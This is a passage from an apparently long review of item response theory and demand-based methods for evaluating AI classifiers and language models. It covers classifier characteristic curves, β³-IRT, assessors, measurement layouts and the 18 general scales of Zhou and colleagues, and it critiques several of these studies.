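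On medical data the same rule could do harm, because some of the unusual patients in the Heart dataset may be correctly diagnosed. The researchers see an advantage in removing such instances when comparing classifiers, because ability may then be a better guide than accuracy. They are more doubtful about removing them from training data, and want a more extensive analysis before drawing conclusions about either use.

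### Classifier characteristic curves

An item characteristic curve shows how likely systems of different ability are to classify one instance correctly. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of one classifier on instances of increasing difficulty. They called this a classifier characteristic curve, adapting it from the person characteristic curve in psychometrics.

For the Heart dataset, they left out the instances with negative discrimination, sorted the rest by difficulty and divided them into six groups of equal size. They then plotted the accuracy of nine classifiers, including a random one, on each group.

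All the real classifiers did well in the two easiest groups, and differences appeared from the third group on. One decision tree was very good on easy instances but had trouble with those of medium difficulty. In the fifth group, a neural network and a support vector machine made no errors, while the two weakest real classifiers were right 81% of the time. In the hardest group, a random forest was the most accurate at 83%, followed by the neural network at 81% and the support vector machine at 78%.

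The most striking curve was that of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an instance using the two most similar training examples. It was the best of the nine classifiers at low and medium difficulty and the second worst on the hardest instances. Its overall accuracy was 93%, below the neural network (97%) and the support vector machine and random forest (both 96%). The overall figures would not show that a user who expected mostly easy cases could still reasonably choose it.

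This method fails when the most similar examples belong to the wrong class. Its collapse on the hardest instances therefore suggests that the fitted difficulty partly measures how mixed the classes are around an instance. That agrees with the earlier finding that class overlap was the main cause of instance hardness.

The differences among the top classifiers on the hardest instances are too small to rely on. With at most 270 patients in six equal groups, each group has no more than 45, so the gap between 83% and 78% is about two patients. The curves also make all the classifiers look better than they would in a clinic, because the researchers had removed the patients on whom strong classifiers tended to fail. A doctor cannot exclude such patients before knowing the diagnosis.

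A second plot grouped the same patients by discrimination instead of difficulty. In general, the classifiers that did best on instances with positive discrimination did worst on those with negative discrimination, where the random classifier came first. Much of this pattern is true by definition, since an instance has negative discrimination when stronger classifiers fail on it more often. Instances with very high discrimination are more useful for testing, because they separated the classifiers so well that a few might be enough to compare two systems. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues say that adaptive testing, which chooses each question according to the answers so far, can give a good estimate of ability with about a dozen questions.

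They also suggest using the curves to choose a classifier for each new case, such as the nearest-neighbour method for easy cases and the random forest for hard ones. This requires estimating a case's difficulty before knowing the right answer, perhaps from how much several classifiers disagree about it or from similar cases in the training data.

### The 2019 article

*Item response theory in AI* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues, 2019), published in *Artificial Intelligence*, is a longer version of this work. It examines how the item response parameters relate to existing measures of instance hardness, and again compares classifiers through their characteristic curves. It also states more openly the position that a classifier's behaviour on one instance makes sense only in relation to the rest of the dataset, and can be compared with other classifiers' behaviour on that instance.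 The results therefore depend on which classifiers the researchers included, a limitation the article accepts in return for a more informative analysis.

*Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (Cardoso, Santos and colleagues, 2025) calls this study the most complete of the early ones and summarises its design. The early study used twelve real datasets and one artificial one, with 128 classifiers from 11 families. It set out a procedure that other researchers could follow and compared the one-, two- and three-parameter models. The three-parameter model gave the most consistent results.

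The 2016 finding about guessing makes that preference a little awkward. The guessing parameter can still improve the fit even if its name no longer describes what it measures, and it allows for weak classifiers sometimes succeeding. But it also adds one more number to estimate for every instance, from an already small set of classifiers.

The article proposes five areas of application:

- improving the classifiers themselves
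- building portfolios of algorithms
- choosing a classifier for a task
- understanding what makes a dataset complex
- evaluating classifiers

It also recommends using fewer than 1,000 instances, because with very many the fitting software may fail to converge or may stop at a suboptimal solution. School tests rarely come near that number, but AI benchmarks often exceed it, so an evaluator who follows this advice often has to work with a sample of the instances.

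### Predicted probabilities instead of right and wrong

Many classifiers give a probability for each class as well as a final answer. One classifier may give the correct class 51% and another 99%, but an ordinary response table records a 1 for both. *β³-IRT* (Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2019) introduces a model that uses the probability itself as the response.

In this model, ability and difficulty both lie between 0 and 1. The formula is easiest to read in terms of odds, where the odds of a number x are x/(1 − x):

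odds of the expected response = (odds of the ability / odds of the difficulty)^a

Here a is the discrimination. An ability of 0.8 has odds of 4, and a difficulty of 0.5 has odds of 1. With a discrimination of 1, the expected response has odds of 4, so the classifier's expected probability for the correct class is 0.8. With a discrimination of 2, the odds are 16 and the expected probability is 0.94. With a discrimination of −1, the expected probability is 0.2. The actual responses vary around the expected value according to a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1.

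Chen and colleagues first tried the model on student answers from 33 online courses. They compared it with an older model for continuous responses, to which they had added a discrimination parameter. The new model was better at predicting unseen answers in every course. They attribute this to its more varied curves, which need not have the usual S shape.

That explanation cannot be right. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

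log-odds of the expected response = a × (log-odds of the ability − log-odds of the difficulty)

The new model is the two-parameter model with ability and difficulty expressed in log-odds. It has the same form as the older model with a discrimination parameter, so both can produce exactly the same predictions. The curves have new shapes only because the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. The better results probably come from the starting values instead. The new model started with abilities and difficulties based on each student's and each question's counts of right and wrong answers, while the older one started with random values.

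Chen and colleagues used nine ordinary classifiers and three artificial ones. One artificial classifier gave every instance a probability of 0.5, and the other two each assigned every instance to a single class. They tested the classifiers on two artificial datasets and on a set of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 3s from 5s. They then reversed the labels of 20% of the test instances.

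Most of the instances with negative discrimination had deliberately reversed labels. When all the labels were correct, no instance had negative discrimination. Instances near the boundary between the classes had high difficulty and low discrimination. As the share of reversed labels grew, the classifiers' estimated abilities stayed almost constant until half of the labels were wrong.

The method works less well when the training data also contain many wrong labels, because the noise then affects the abilities of all the classifiers. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with a small, clean training set and adding instances that the model does not flag. The level of noise that causes problems must depend on the dataset and the classifiers. In the Cassini experiment, the model identified all 20 noisy instances even though the training data had the same 10% noise as the test data. However, Cassini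 has simple, well-separated classes, and the study used more than ten times as many classifiers.

A more basic problem is that the formula does not fix the direction of the ability and difficulty scales. A high response can come from an able classifier on an easy instance with positive discrimination, or from a weak classifier on a hard instance with negative discrimination. Reversing both scales and the sign of every discrimination leaves the expected responses unchanged. Chen and colleagues handle this by assuming that discrimination is more often positive than negative, and by estimating it separately from ability and difficulty. The assumption is safe when most labels in the dataset are right.

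Ability in this model can differ sharply from accuracy. These are five of the nine ordinary classifiers on the digits, with a fifth of the test labels reversed:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average probability given to the labelled class | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.3% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 77.8% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| AdaBoost | 77.5% | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 72.0% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
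| Naive Bayes | 64.3% | 0.64 | 0.74 |

A classifier that recognised every digit would score only 80% here, so the first three are close to the maximum. AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, has the third-highest accuracy of the nine but the lowest ability. It usually chose the right class but gave it a probability only slightly above one half.

Chen and colleagues present ability as a new measure of how good a classifier's probabilities are, one that accounts for each instance's difficulty and discrimination. The digit results give some reason to doubt this measure, because the ranking of the nine classifiers by ability resembles their ranking by average probability for the labelled class (correlation 0.83), and that average rewards overconfidence. Suppose a classifier is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of instance in a two-class task. If it assigns a probability of 70% to the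 class it predicts, its average is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it assigns 100% instead, its average rises to 0.70.

The Brier score and log loss, two standard measures that penalize false confidence, had almost no correlation with ability (−0.05 each). AdaBoost had the best log loss of the nine classifiers and naive Bayes the second worst. The comparison is less clear because, on the reversed labels, these measures also penalize a classifier that is rightly confident. Still, a user who needs trustworthy probabilities, for example to decide when a doctor should check the result, needs more than this ability figure.

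### Whole datasets as instances

Researchers usually compare classifiers on a collection of datasets, and item response models can help them decide which datasets are worth including. They can either fit a model to the instances within each dataset and then average the parameters, or treat each dataset as a single instance.

*Decoding machine learning benchmarks* (Cardoso, Santos and colleagues, 2020) analysed 60 of the 72 datasets in OpenML-CC18, a collection its curators chose as a standard test for classifiers, and averaged the results within each dataset. Of the other 12 datasets, 11 were too large and the fitting software failed on one. In 49 of the 60, fewer than 27% of the instances had a difficulty above 1, the paper's threshold for a hard instance. Only seven datasets had a majority of hard instances. The datasets with the most hard instances also tended to have the fewest with high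 discrimination, so they were not very useful for telling classifiers apart.

The later study by Cardoso and colleagues reports average parameters for each of the 60 datasets. Five of them had negative average discrimination, and all five were among the ten most difficult. One of these, ilpd, contains records of 416 liver patients and 167 other people. On ilpd, the always-wrong classifier scored higher than the always-right one, which came last. Removing the instances with negative discrimination again reversed the order.

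Cardoso and colleagues suggest that the unequal class sizes may have contributed, and that such a dataset may not belong in a benchmark. Alternatively, the scale may have been reversed. Without guessing, the three-parameter model has the same ambiguity as β³-IRT, and the average guessing parameter for this dataset was 0.00. If the software produced the reversed scale, the result is little evidence about the quality of the data. Including an artificial classifier that is always right is an easy way to catch this problem, whatever its cause.

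The finding that most of OpenML-CC18 is easy also depends heavily on the classifiers used. Both studies used 139 classifiers, but 120 of them were neural networks that differed only in depth, from 1 layer to 120. Other datasets might well be hard for different types of classifier.

To combine results across datasets, Cardoso and colleagues used Glicko-2, a rating system for chess players. They treated each dataset as a tournament in which every classifier was matched against every other, and the one with the higher item response score won the match. Random forests had the highest ability score. Comparing the classifiers on a selected half of the datasets worked about as well as using the full set and would save computing time. However, the half was selected from the same data used to judge it.

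In *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity and Benchmark Selection*, Pereira, de Queiroz and colleagues (2025) treated each dataset as one instance and used the performance of 95 classifiers on 509 datasets to estimate each dataset's difficulty and discrimination. A classifier that does well on the difficult datasets gets a high ability estimate. They then trained another model to predict a new dataset's difficulty and discrimination from measures of its complexity, without fitting the item response model again. They proposed two benchmarks of 30 datasets each, one chosen for variety and the other for difficulty.

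This improves on picking datasets at random from a public collection and on averaging accuracies that aren't comparable. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues noted in 2016 that high accuracy is easy to reach when nearly all instances belong to one of two classes, but hard to reach with ten classes of equal size. A classifier's result on a whole dataset is still an aggregate score, so this analysis can help researchers choose benchmarks but cannot replace the results on individual instances.

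### Five limits of classical item response theory

In 2024, in the part of the tutorial by Lalor and colleagues that covers advanced topics, Hernández-Orallo listed five limits of the classical models:

1. They use a simple, fixed curve, usually the logistic one, and some measures of performance are not a matter of right or wrong.
2. They give each system one ability and each instance one difficulty, which rarely explains everything a system does on general or complex tasks.
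3. Even models with several abilities do not arrange them in a hierarchy, with broad abilities above narrow ones.
4. They cannot predict success on a new instance, because they need other systems' results to estimate its difficulty.
5. They are population-dependent. A system's ability depends on which other systems the evaluator tested, and for AI that choice is often arbitrary and quickly out of date.

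Researchers have extended the models to address several of these problems. β³-IRT accepts responses other than right and wrong, and other versions use several abilities. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) keeps a single ability but adds a second indicator for each system, called generality. *When AI Difficulty is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) predicts the difficulty of new instances from their features. Hernández-Orallo considers prediction and population-dependence critical for AI, and thinks both need approaches from outside item response theory.

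## Describing instances by what they demand

An item response model cannot assign a difficulty to the sum 316184915 + 269435716 if no system has tried it. But anyone can see it is harder than 31 + 26, because the numbers are longer and the adding involves carrying. José Hernández-Orallo and his collaborators therefore want evaluators to describe instances by their demands, which are properties, such as the number of digits, that someone can rate without running any system. A model that links demands to success can then predict how systems will do on new instances. Most users of AI need such predictions, because the next case a hospital or a software company gives to a system is almost never in the benchmark.

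### The linear logistic test model

In the tutorial by Lalor and colleagues, Hernández-Orallo suggests three features that might make a sum hard: the number of digits, the amount of carrying and the variety of digits. The linear logistic test model, which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer described in 1973, combines such features into a difficulty. It is the one-parameter model with one change, which is that a weighted sum of demands replaces the separate difficulty of each instance:

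b = w₀ + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃

Here q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the instance's demands, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights, and w₀ sets the zero of the scale. An evaluator uses the model as follows:

1. Experts choose the demands and rate every instance on them. The result is a table called the Q-matrix, with one row per instance and one column per demand.
2. The fitting software estimates the weights and the systems' abilities from the response table.
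3. The evaluator compares the fit with that of the ordinary one-parameter model. If it is significantly worse, the experts have missed something that makes instances hard.
4. For a new instance, the experts rate the demands and the formula gives the difficulty.

Suppose the weights are 0.2 for each digit, 0.5 for each carry and 0.1 for each different digit, and w₀ is −2. These are invented weights, applied to Hernández-Orallo's four sums and a system of ability 1:

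| Sum | Digits | Carries | Different digits | Difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 + 26 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −1.2 | 90% |
| 39 + 96 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.3 | 79% |
| 111111111 + 333333333 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0.0 | 73% |
| 316184915 + 269435716 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 3.2 | 10% |

The software estimates only four numbers here, however many sums are in the table, whereas the one-parameter model must estimate a difficulty for each sum. This suits AI response tables, which have many instances and few systems. However, the comparison in step 3 is too strict for these tables, because with thousands of instances even a trivial misfit becomes statistically significant. Checking how well the model predicts sums that were not used to fit it is more informative.

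A weighted sum of demands can also badly misjudge difficulty. The addition 555555555 + 555555555 has nine carries, so the formula gives it a difficulty of 4.4 and the system a 3% chance of answering correctly, lower than for any sum in the table. A person would find it easy because nearly every column is the same. An expert could add a demand for how much the columns differ, but only after noticing the problem. The model also still gives each system a single ability, so it cannot describe a system that can handle long numbers but carries badly.

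### Predicting difficulty from raw features

An instance's difficulty can be estimated without experts. In *When AI Difficulty is Easy* (2022), Martínez-Plumed and colleagues fitted an item response model to get a difficulty for each instance. They then trained a second model to predict that difficulty from the instance's own features, which could be measurements, pixels or text. Predicting the difficulty of a new instance requires only the second model.

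They tried this on 18 benchmarks, from handwriting recognition to theorem proving. One has 20,000 images of letters, each described by 16 measurements, and results from 174 classifiers. Its predicted difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the fitted ones. Across the 12 benchmarks of this kind, the average correlation was 0.79 for predicting the one-parameter model's difficulties and 0.65 for predicting the share of systems that failed.

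The researchers recommend the one-parameter difficulty partly for this reason. But when every system has attempted every instance, the one-parameter model ranks the instances exactly as the share of failures does, so the gain must come from something other than the ranking, such as the different spacing of the values or the removal of extreme ones before training.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call the results more than satisfactory on 15 of the 18 benchmarks. The other three were a set of small photographs and two sets of film reviews, the only text benchmarks. On the photographs, the typical error was nearly twice that of always guessing the average difficulty. On the reviews, no method reached a rank correlation above 0.18. The review benchmarks had only 872 instances each and 10 or 12 systems, so these results may not generalize to other text. Still, the method did not succeed on either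 benchmark made of text, the material that evaluators of language models mostly use.

### Choosing features that explain failure

People may not be able to interpret a feature that predicts difficulty. In *Not a Number* (2022), Burnell, Burden and colleagues instead use theory to choose features. They separate relevant features, which should make a task harder, from irrelevant ones, which should make no difference. For a self-driving car, fog is relevant and the colour of an obstacle is not. Irrelevant features are worth recording because a system whose performance depends on them is not robust.

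The data come from the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents had to solve tasks from animal cognition research in a simulated 3D arena. They cover 68 agents and 99 of the simplest tasks, where the agent only had to reach a reward in an open space. The relevant features were the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it. The irrelevant features were its colour and whether it was on the left or the right.

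Two agents, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, so a user would know when to trust it. Sparklemotion failed unpredictably at all reward sizes and distances, but it did better with rewards on its left than on its right. Over all 68 agents, the side the reward was on had a correlation of only 0.02 with success, so a feature can be irrelevant on average and still matter a lot for one system.

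Burnell and colleagues also tested whether the features predicted success on tasks they had set aside. Predictions based on each agent's usual accuracy were wrong 33.6% of the time. A decision tree given the agent and all the task features was wrong 19.7% of the time, or 20.6% with only the three relevant features.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit. The accuracy method seems to have predicted success at random, at a rate equal to the accuracy, since the version that used one accuracy for all agents was wrong more often (48.0%) than always predicting success (45.3%). For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, guessing this way is wrong 42% of the time, while always predicting success is wrong only 30% of the time. The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities is a fairer measure, and it fell by about a sixth, from 17.6% to 14.8%, when all the features were used.

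### Assessors

The decision tree is a simple example of an assessor, a separate model trained to predict whether a system will succeed on an instance. An assessor learns from instance results in past tests and outputs a probability of success, without needing to estimate difficulty or ability. Because it works before the system runs, it can send a hard question to a stronger system or to a person. In the supplement to a later study, Zhou and colleagues mention a small assessor that rejected nearly half of a larger language model's failures in advance. That number is hard to judge without knowing how many successes the assessor also rejected, since rejecting everything would catch all the failures.

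The usual measure of an assessor, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), avoids this problem. It is the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A perfect assessor scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. Predicting the system's average accuracy for every instance also scores 0.5, because successes and failures then get the same probability.

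An early test on language models was discouraging. Hernández-Orallo reported in 2024 that a small assessor, trained on the results of 12 language models on BIG-bench, had an AUROC of 0.61 on new questions of the same kind. That was better than the models' own confidence, measured by the probabilities they gave to their answers, but on unfamiliar kinds of question the assessor was not significantly better. Larger assessors did better, so some of the weakness may have come from this one's small size of 60 million parameters.

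That assessor read the text of the questions. A text model can learn that questions containing certain words are often answered incorrectly, but those clues may be useless in another subject. A demand such as the number of carries in a sum means the same thing in a physics problem as in a tax return, which is the main reason to expect assessors that use demands to predict better on unfamiliar material.

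### Measurement layouts

When a system fails a long sum with many carries, the trouble could be the length or the carrying, and its results on other sums may show which. If it can add 111111111 and 333333333 but not 39 and 96, the trouble is probably carrying. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) turns this reasoning into a statistical method. The method uses a network called a measurement layout, which connects the features of each task to the capabilities of one system and then to its chance of success.

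A simple layout for addition could have two capabilities, L for length and C for carrying:

P = logistic(L − digits) × logistic(C − carries)

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The two parts are multiplied because a system needs both, and skill with long numbers does not make up for bad carrying. For a system with L = 12 and C = 1, the formula gives a 70% chance on 111111111 + 333333333, 27% on 39 + 96 and 2% on 316184915 + 269435716.

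In practice the capabilities are unknown, so the evaluator estimates them from the system's results by Bayesian inference. The evaluator starts with a wide range of plausible values for L and C. Each success or failure then shifts probability towards the values that would have made it likely. This gives a range for each capability, which stays wide if the tasks do not separate the two. The evaluator can then use the layout to predict success on a new task. This method needs results from only one system, which matters when few systems are available. In the tutorial, Hernández-Orallo describes addition results from ten GPT models and asks whether ten is too few for item response theory.

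Burden and colleagues applied this to the same 68 Animal-AI agents, using 69 tasks. Their model gave each agent a navigation ability, a visual ability, a preference for left or right, and a noise level. Tasks demanded more navigation ability when the reward was farther away or behind the agent, and more visual ability when the reward was smaller. The chance of success was the product of the navigation and visual parts, adjusted for noise. Some mid-ranked agents with similar success rates had clearly different abilities.

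The method had few failures from which to estimate the abilities of the strongest agents. An agent called Trrrr succeeded on 99% of the tasks, so its estimates reached the maximum on both scales, 5.3 for navigation and 1.9 for vision. Those maxima correspond to the most distant and the smallest rewards in the test. The tasks also made it hard to separate the effect of a reward's distance from the effect of its being behind the agent, because rewards behind the agent tended to be far away. The two features had a correlation of 0.66 in the 99 tasks of the earlier study.

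The larger burden is expert labour. Experts have to choose which capabilities each type of task requires and decide whether strength in one can compensate for weakness in another, and the estimates are only as good as those decisions.

### Eighteen general scales

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to do this work once for all written tasks. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed are among its authors.

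The study rates every instance on 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two are atypicality, meaning how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. A separate figure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

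Volume has its own scale because question writers often make a test harder by making it longer. Ten easy sums in one question demand no more quantitative reasoning than one, but a system that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Without the volume scale, that drop would look like weak arithmetic.

Each scale runs from 0, no demand, to 5+, with a written description and three example questions for each level. To make level 4 on one scale mean about as much as level 4 on another, Zhou and colleagues base the levels on how many people can answer a question. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. More formally, a question is at level *l* if at least 95% of samples of 10^*l* people would include someone who answers correctly. The published definition takes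 the highest such *l*, but Zhou and colleagues must mean the lowest, because a larger sample is always more likely to include a correct answer.

The researchers did not test these proportions on people, and one of their examples does not fit them. They suggest that the Sally–Anne task may be at level 4 for modelling other minds. In this task, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. By the rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 should answer correctly, but most children can by the age of about five.

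They also want ratios between levels to be meaningful, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They interpret doubling the demand as halving the log-odds of success. If that were right, a system that starts with a better than even chance of success could never fall below 50%, because its log-odds would stay positive however many times they were halved. But the curves they fit to their data do fall below 50%, so the levels are better read as an ordering with roughly even steps.

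*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to supply the missing calibration. It starts with questions with known human success rates, uses a language model to adjust those rates to the world population, and converts the results into levels. This is better than a rule of thumb, although the adjustment again depends on a language model's judgement.

### How GPT-4o rated the instances

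Zhou and colleagues took 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each question on each scale. After cleaning, this left 16,108 questions and 289,944 ratings. People would need roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours to produce that many ratings, since rating 50 questions on a single scale took a person 30 to 60 minutes.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers chose 50 questions for each scale. Three people rated each question, discussed any large disagreements and settled on a level. GPT-4o's agreement with these settled levels averaged 0.86 on the r_WG index, where 0.7 usually counts as good. Before the discussion, the raters' agreement with each other averaged 0.83.

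These figures are less reassuring than they look, because r_WG compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ones:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings)

Ratings chosen at random from six equally likely levels have a variance of about 2.92. If GPT-4o were exactly one level away from the settled rating on every question, each pair of ratings would have a variance of 0.5, and the agreement index, r_WG, would still be 0.83. One level is a large error on this scale, where each level is meant to be ten times rarer than the last. In one passage of their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues called the r_WG figures rank correlations, which would be stronger evidence that GPT-4o orders the questions as people do. They used r_WG throughout the published article.

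The five people who rated the questions were all authors of the study. They knew what the scales were for and may have interpreted them more consistently than outsiders would. Even so, they sometimes misread terms, lacked the knowledge to judge hard questions, or could not explain their own ratings afterwards. Their lack of knowledge will matter more as questions get harder.

The choice of rater made little difference among strong models. DeepSeek-V3, a large model with public weights, agreed with the settled levels almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.83), and its ratings predicted success about as well. A much smaller Llama model reached 0.74, and its ratings gave moderately worse predictions.

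However, the study also used GPT-4o to flag questions with doubtful answers or wording for removal. A researcher checked 50 of the questions flagged for a wrong answer, agreed with 32% of the flags and was uncertain about 62%. GPT-4o was also one of the two models that marked the answers, and one of the 15 language models tested. The researchers removed about 12% of the questions because the two markers did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right.

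It then turned out to be the most predictable of the 15 models. Its ratings cannot fully explain this, because it was also the easiest to predict for two assessors that did not use them. A more likely cause is that questions were removed where its answers were hard to mark, though the study does not test this.

### Drawing an ability profile

The same ratings give each system an ability on each of the 18 scales. For natural science, the procedure has three steps:

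1. For each level, select the questions rated at that level for natural science and no higher on any other scale. This makes it less likely that some other demand caused a failure.
2. Calculate the share of these questions that the system answered correctly, and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the shares.
3. Read off the level at which the curve passes through 50%. In practice, the researchers use the area under the curve, which usually comes to about the same.

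After the first step, 3,785 of the 16,108 questions remained for Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. The model answered 62% of them correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because the share of correct answers at each level would not change.

This is an advantage over the average, but it has limits. The top level includes everything from 5 upwards, so replacing its questions with harder ones would lower a system's success at that level, and therefore its measured ability. The selection in step 1 also makes the curve depend on how the demands are correlated in the collection, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement. For example, a natural-science question at level 4 can also require logical reasoning at level 4, and a failure on it will count against both abilities.

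For the strongest systems, part of the curve is an assumption. The researchers add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and give it half the total weight in the fit. Any ability above 5 is an extrapolation towards that point. The strongest system they tested was a December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, and the curves for models released since then will depend on this assumption even more.

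The profiles help explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Researchers describe both as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 respectively. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels of only 2, 1 and 0, while the hard olympiad problems require levels around 4 and sometimes 5. The difference in how much reasoning each test requires can therefore help explain the two scores, without an argument about whether the model "can reason".

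Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models trained to reason step by step were better at quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, at modelling other minds.

Even before any system takes a benchmark, the ratings can show what it measures. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as sensitive to a demand if its questions average at least level 2 with a standard deviation of at least 1. By this rule, a benchmark of medical calculations was sensitive only to attention and scanning, the ability to find details in a long text. None of the 20 benchmarks measured exactly the capabilities it was meant to. The exact cut-offs are arbitrary, and an average error of nearly a level in the ratings could move a benchmark across them.

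### Predicting success on new tasks and benchmarks

To predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each language model. Its inputs were the 18 demands and unguessability. They tested it on new questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks they had left out of training, and finally on whole benchmarks they had left out:

| Test questions | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
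| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The calibration error is the average gap between predicted chances and actual success rates. An error of 0.04 means that when the forest predicts a 70% chance of success, the true rate is typically within a few points of that.

These results are far better than the early assessor's 0.61, although the two studies used different questions and systems. The AUROC figures are averages weighted toward more accurate models, and small models were harder to predict.

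A fairer comparison is with the two assessors that read the questions as text. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, did as well as the random forest using demands on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones (0.79 against 0.81). A simpler assessor based on word meanings scored 0.74 on new tasks. Both fell further behind on new benchmarks, as would be expected if text models learn clues that hold only within a subject. Once the ratings existed, the random forest took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

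According to Zhou and colleagues, an important part of the predictability comes from atypicality, volume and unguessability, which are not capabilities. Knowing that a question has four options and is widely available online helps to predict whether a system will answer it correctly, but does not explain what the system can do.

Zhou and colleagues do not measure the systems' own confidence on their new tasks and benchmarks, so they leave out the comparison that the early assessor failed. They instead cite earlier work in which confidence was no better than external assessors. Confidence is a serious alternative because it reflects what the particular system knows. Two chemistry questions can make identical demands even though the system has learned the answer to only one of them, and an assessor given only the demands could not tell them apart. But using confidence requires running the system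 first, and many companies do not reveal the probabilities behind their systems' answers.

PredictaBoard, a 2025 benchmark co-created by Lorenzo Pacchiardi, scores a language model together with a method for predicting its failures. The supplement mentions it as a possible way to compare the demand-based assessor with others.

People also need help with such predictions. The supplement cites one study in which people were only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance, and another in which they tended to overestimate language models after using them.

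### Who chooses the demands

In the addition example, an expert chose the digits and carries. For the general scales, Zhou and colleagues adapted seven broad capabilities from an existing list based on human psychology, animal research and AI, then divided some of them further after several rounds of discussion. They kept two scales separate if many tasks could require a high level of one but not the other, even if the two usually go together in current benchmarks. Only two pairs of scales had a correlation above 0.8, and both involved the scale for learning and abstraction.

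The researchers chose not to derive the list from the results of current systems, because a capability that doesn't distinguish today's models may distinguish next year's. Before 2025, for example, reasoning scales might have been of little use for evaluating models that did not reason step by step. This choice means the method does not guarantee that the chosen scales measure what causes failures. A language model may fail because of something people have no word for. Good predictions on new benchmarks are some evidence against this worry, but an AUROC of 0.75 leaves many failures unexplained. The researchers also concede in the supplement that every such list reflects a culture.

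The choice of scales becomes more important as others adopt them. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings to choose small subsets of a benchmark, so evaluators don't have to run a system on all of it. GPT-4o can rate questions as soon as they are written. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) focuses on what systems tend to do rather than what they can do. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares ability profiles with the demands of jobs. It warns that a task may have a hidden demand that the system cannot reliably meet. The comparison will not reveal such a demand if none of the 18 scales covers it.

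The present scales cover only text, with little on navigation and nothing on images or robotics, and few good questions reach level 5 or above. Zhou and colleagues plan to add scales and higher levels. Adding higher levels will be difficult while they are defined by the share of people who could answer a question. By the rule of thumb, only one person in ten billion could answer a question at level 11, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. Beyond about level 10, the scales will need another definition of difficulty and raters who can recognise it.

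## The case for a single score, and when instance models change the ranking

Counting right answers is much less work than rating questions on 18 scales, and for many decisions the count is enough. A company choosing between a model that answers 85% of its test questions correctly and one that answers 60% does not need an item response model. A developer checking whether a change to the training code broke something does not need one either.

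An average is also hard to manipulate. Once an evaluator has fixed the questions and the marking rule, everyone who calculates a system's average gets the same number, and adding another system to the table does not change it. An analyst who fits an item response model has to choose the number of parameters, the fitting method and which other systems to include, and different choices can produce different rankings.

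The data may not settle these choices. *Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the general scales project, fitted statistical models with one to four parameters per question to the results of 12 language models. Its method, which estimates the parameters with neural networks, correctly predicted 79.5% of unseen results with one parameter, 75.6% with two and 80.0% with four. A company that dislikes its place in one ranking could argue for another. It can also choose which benchmarks to report, and averaging scores does not prevent that.

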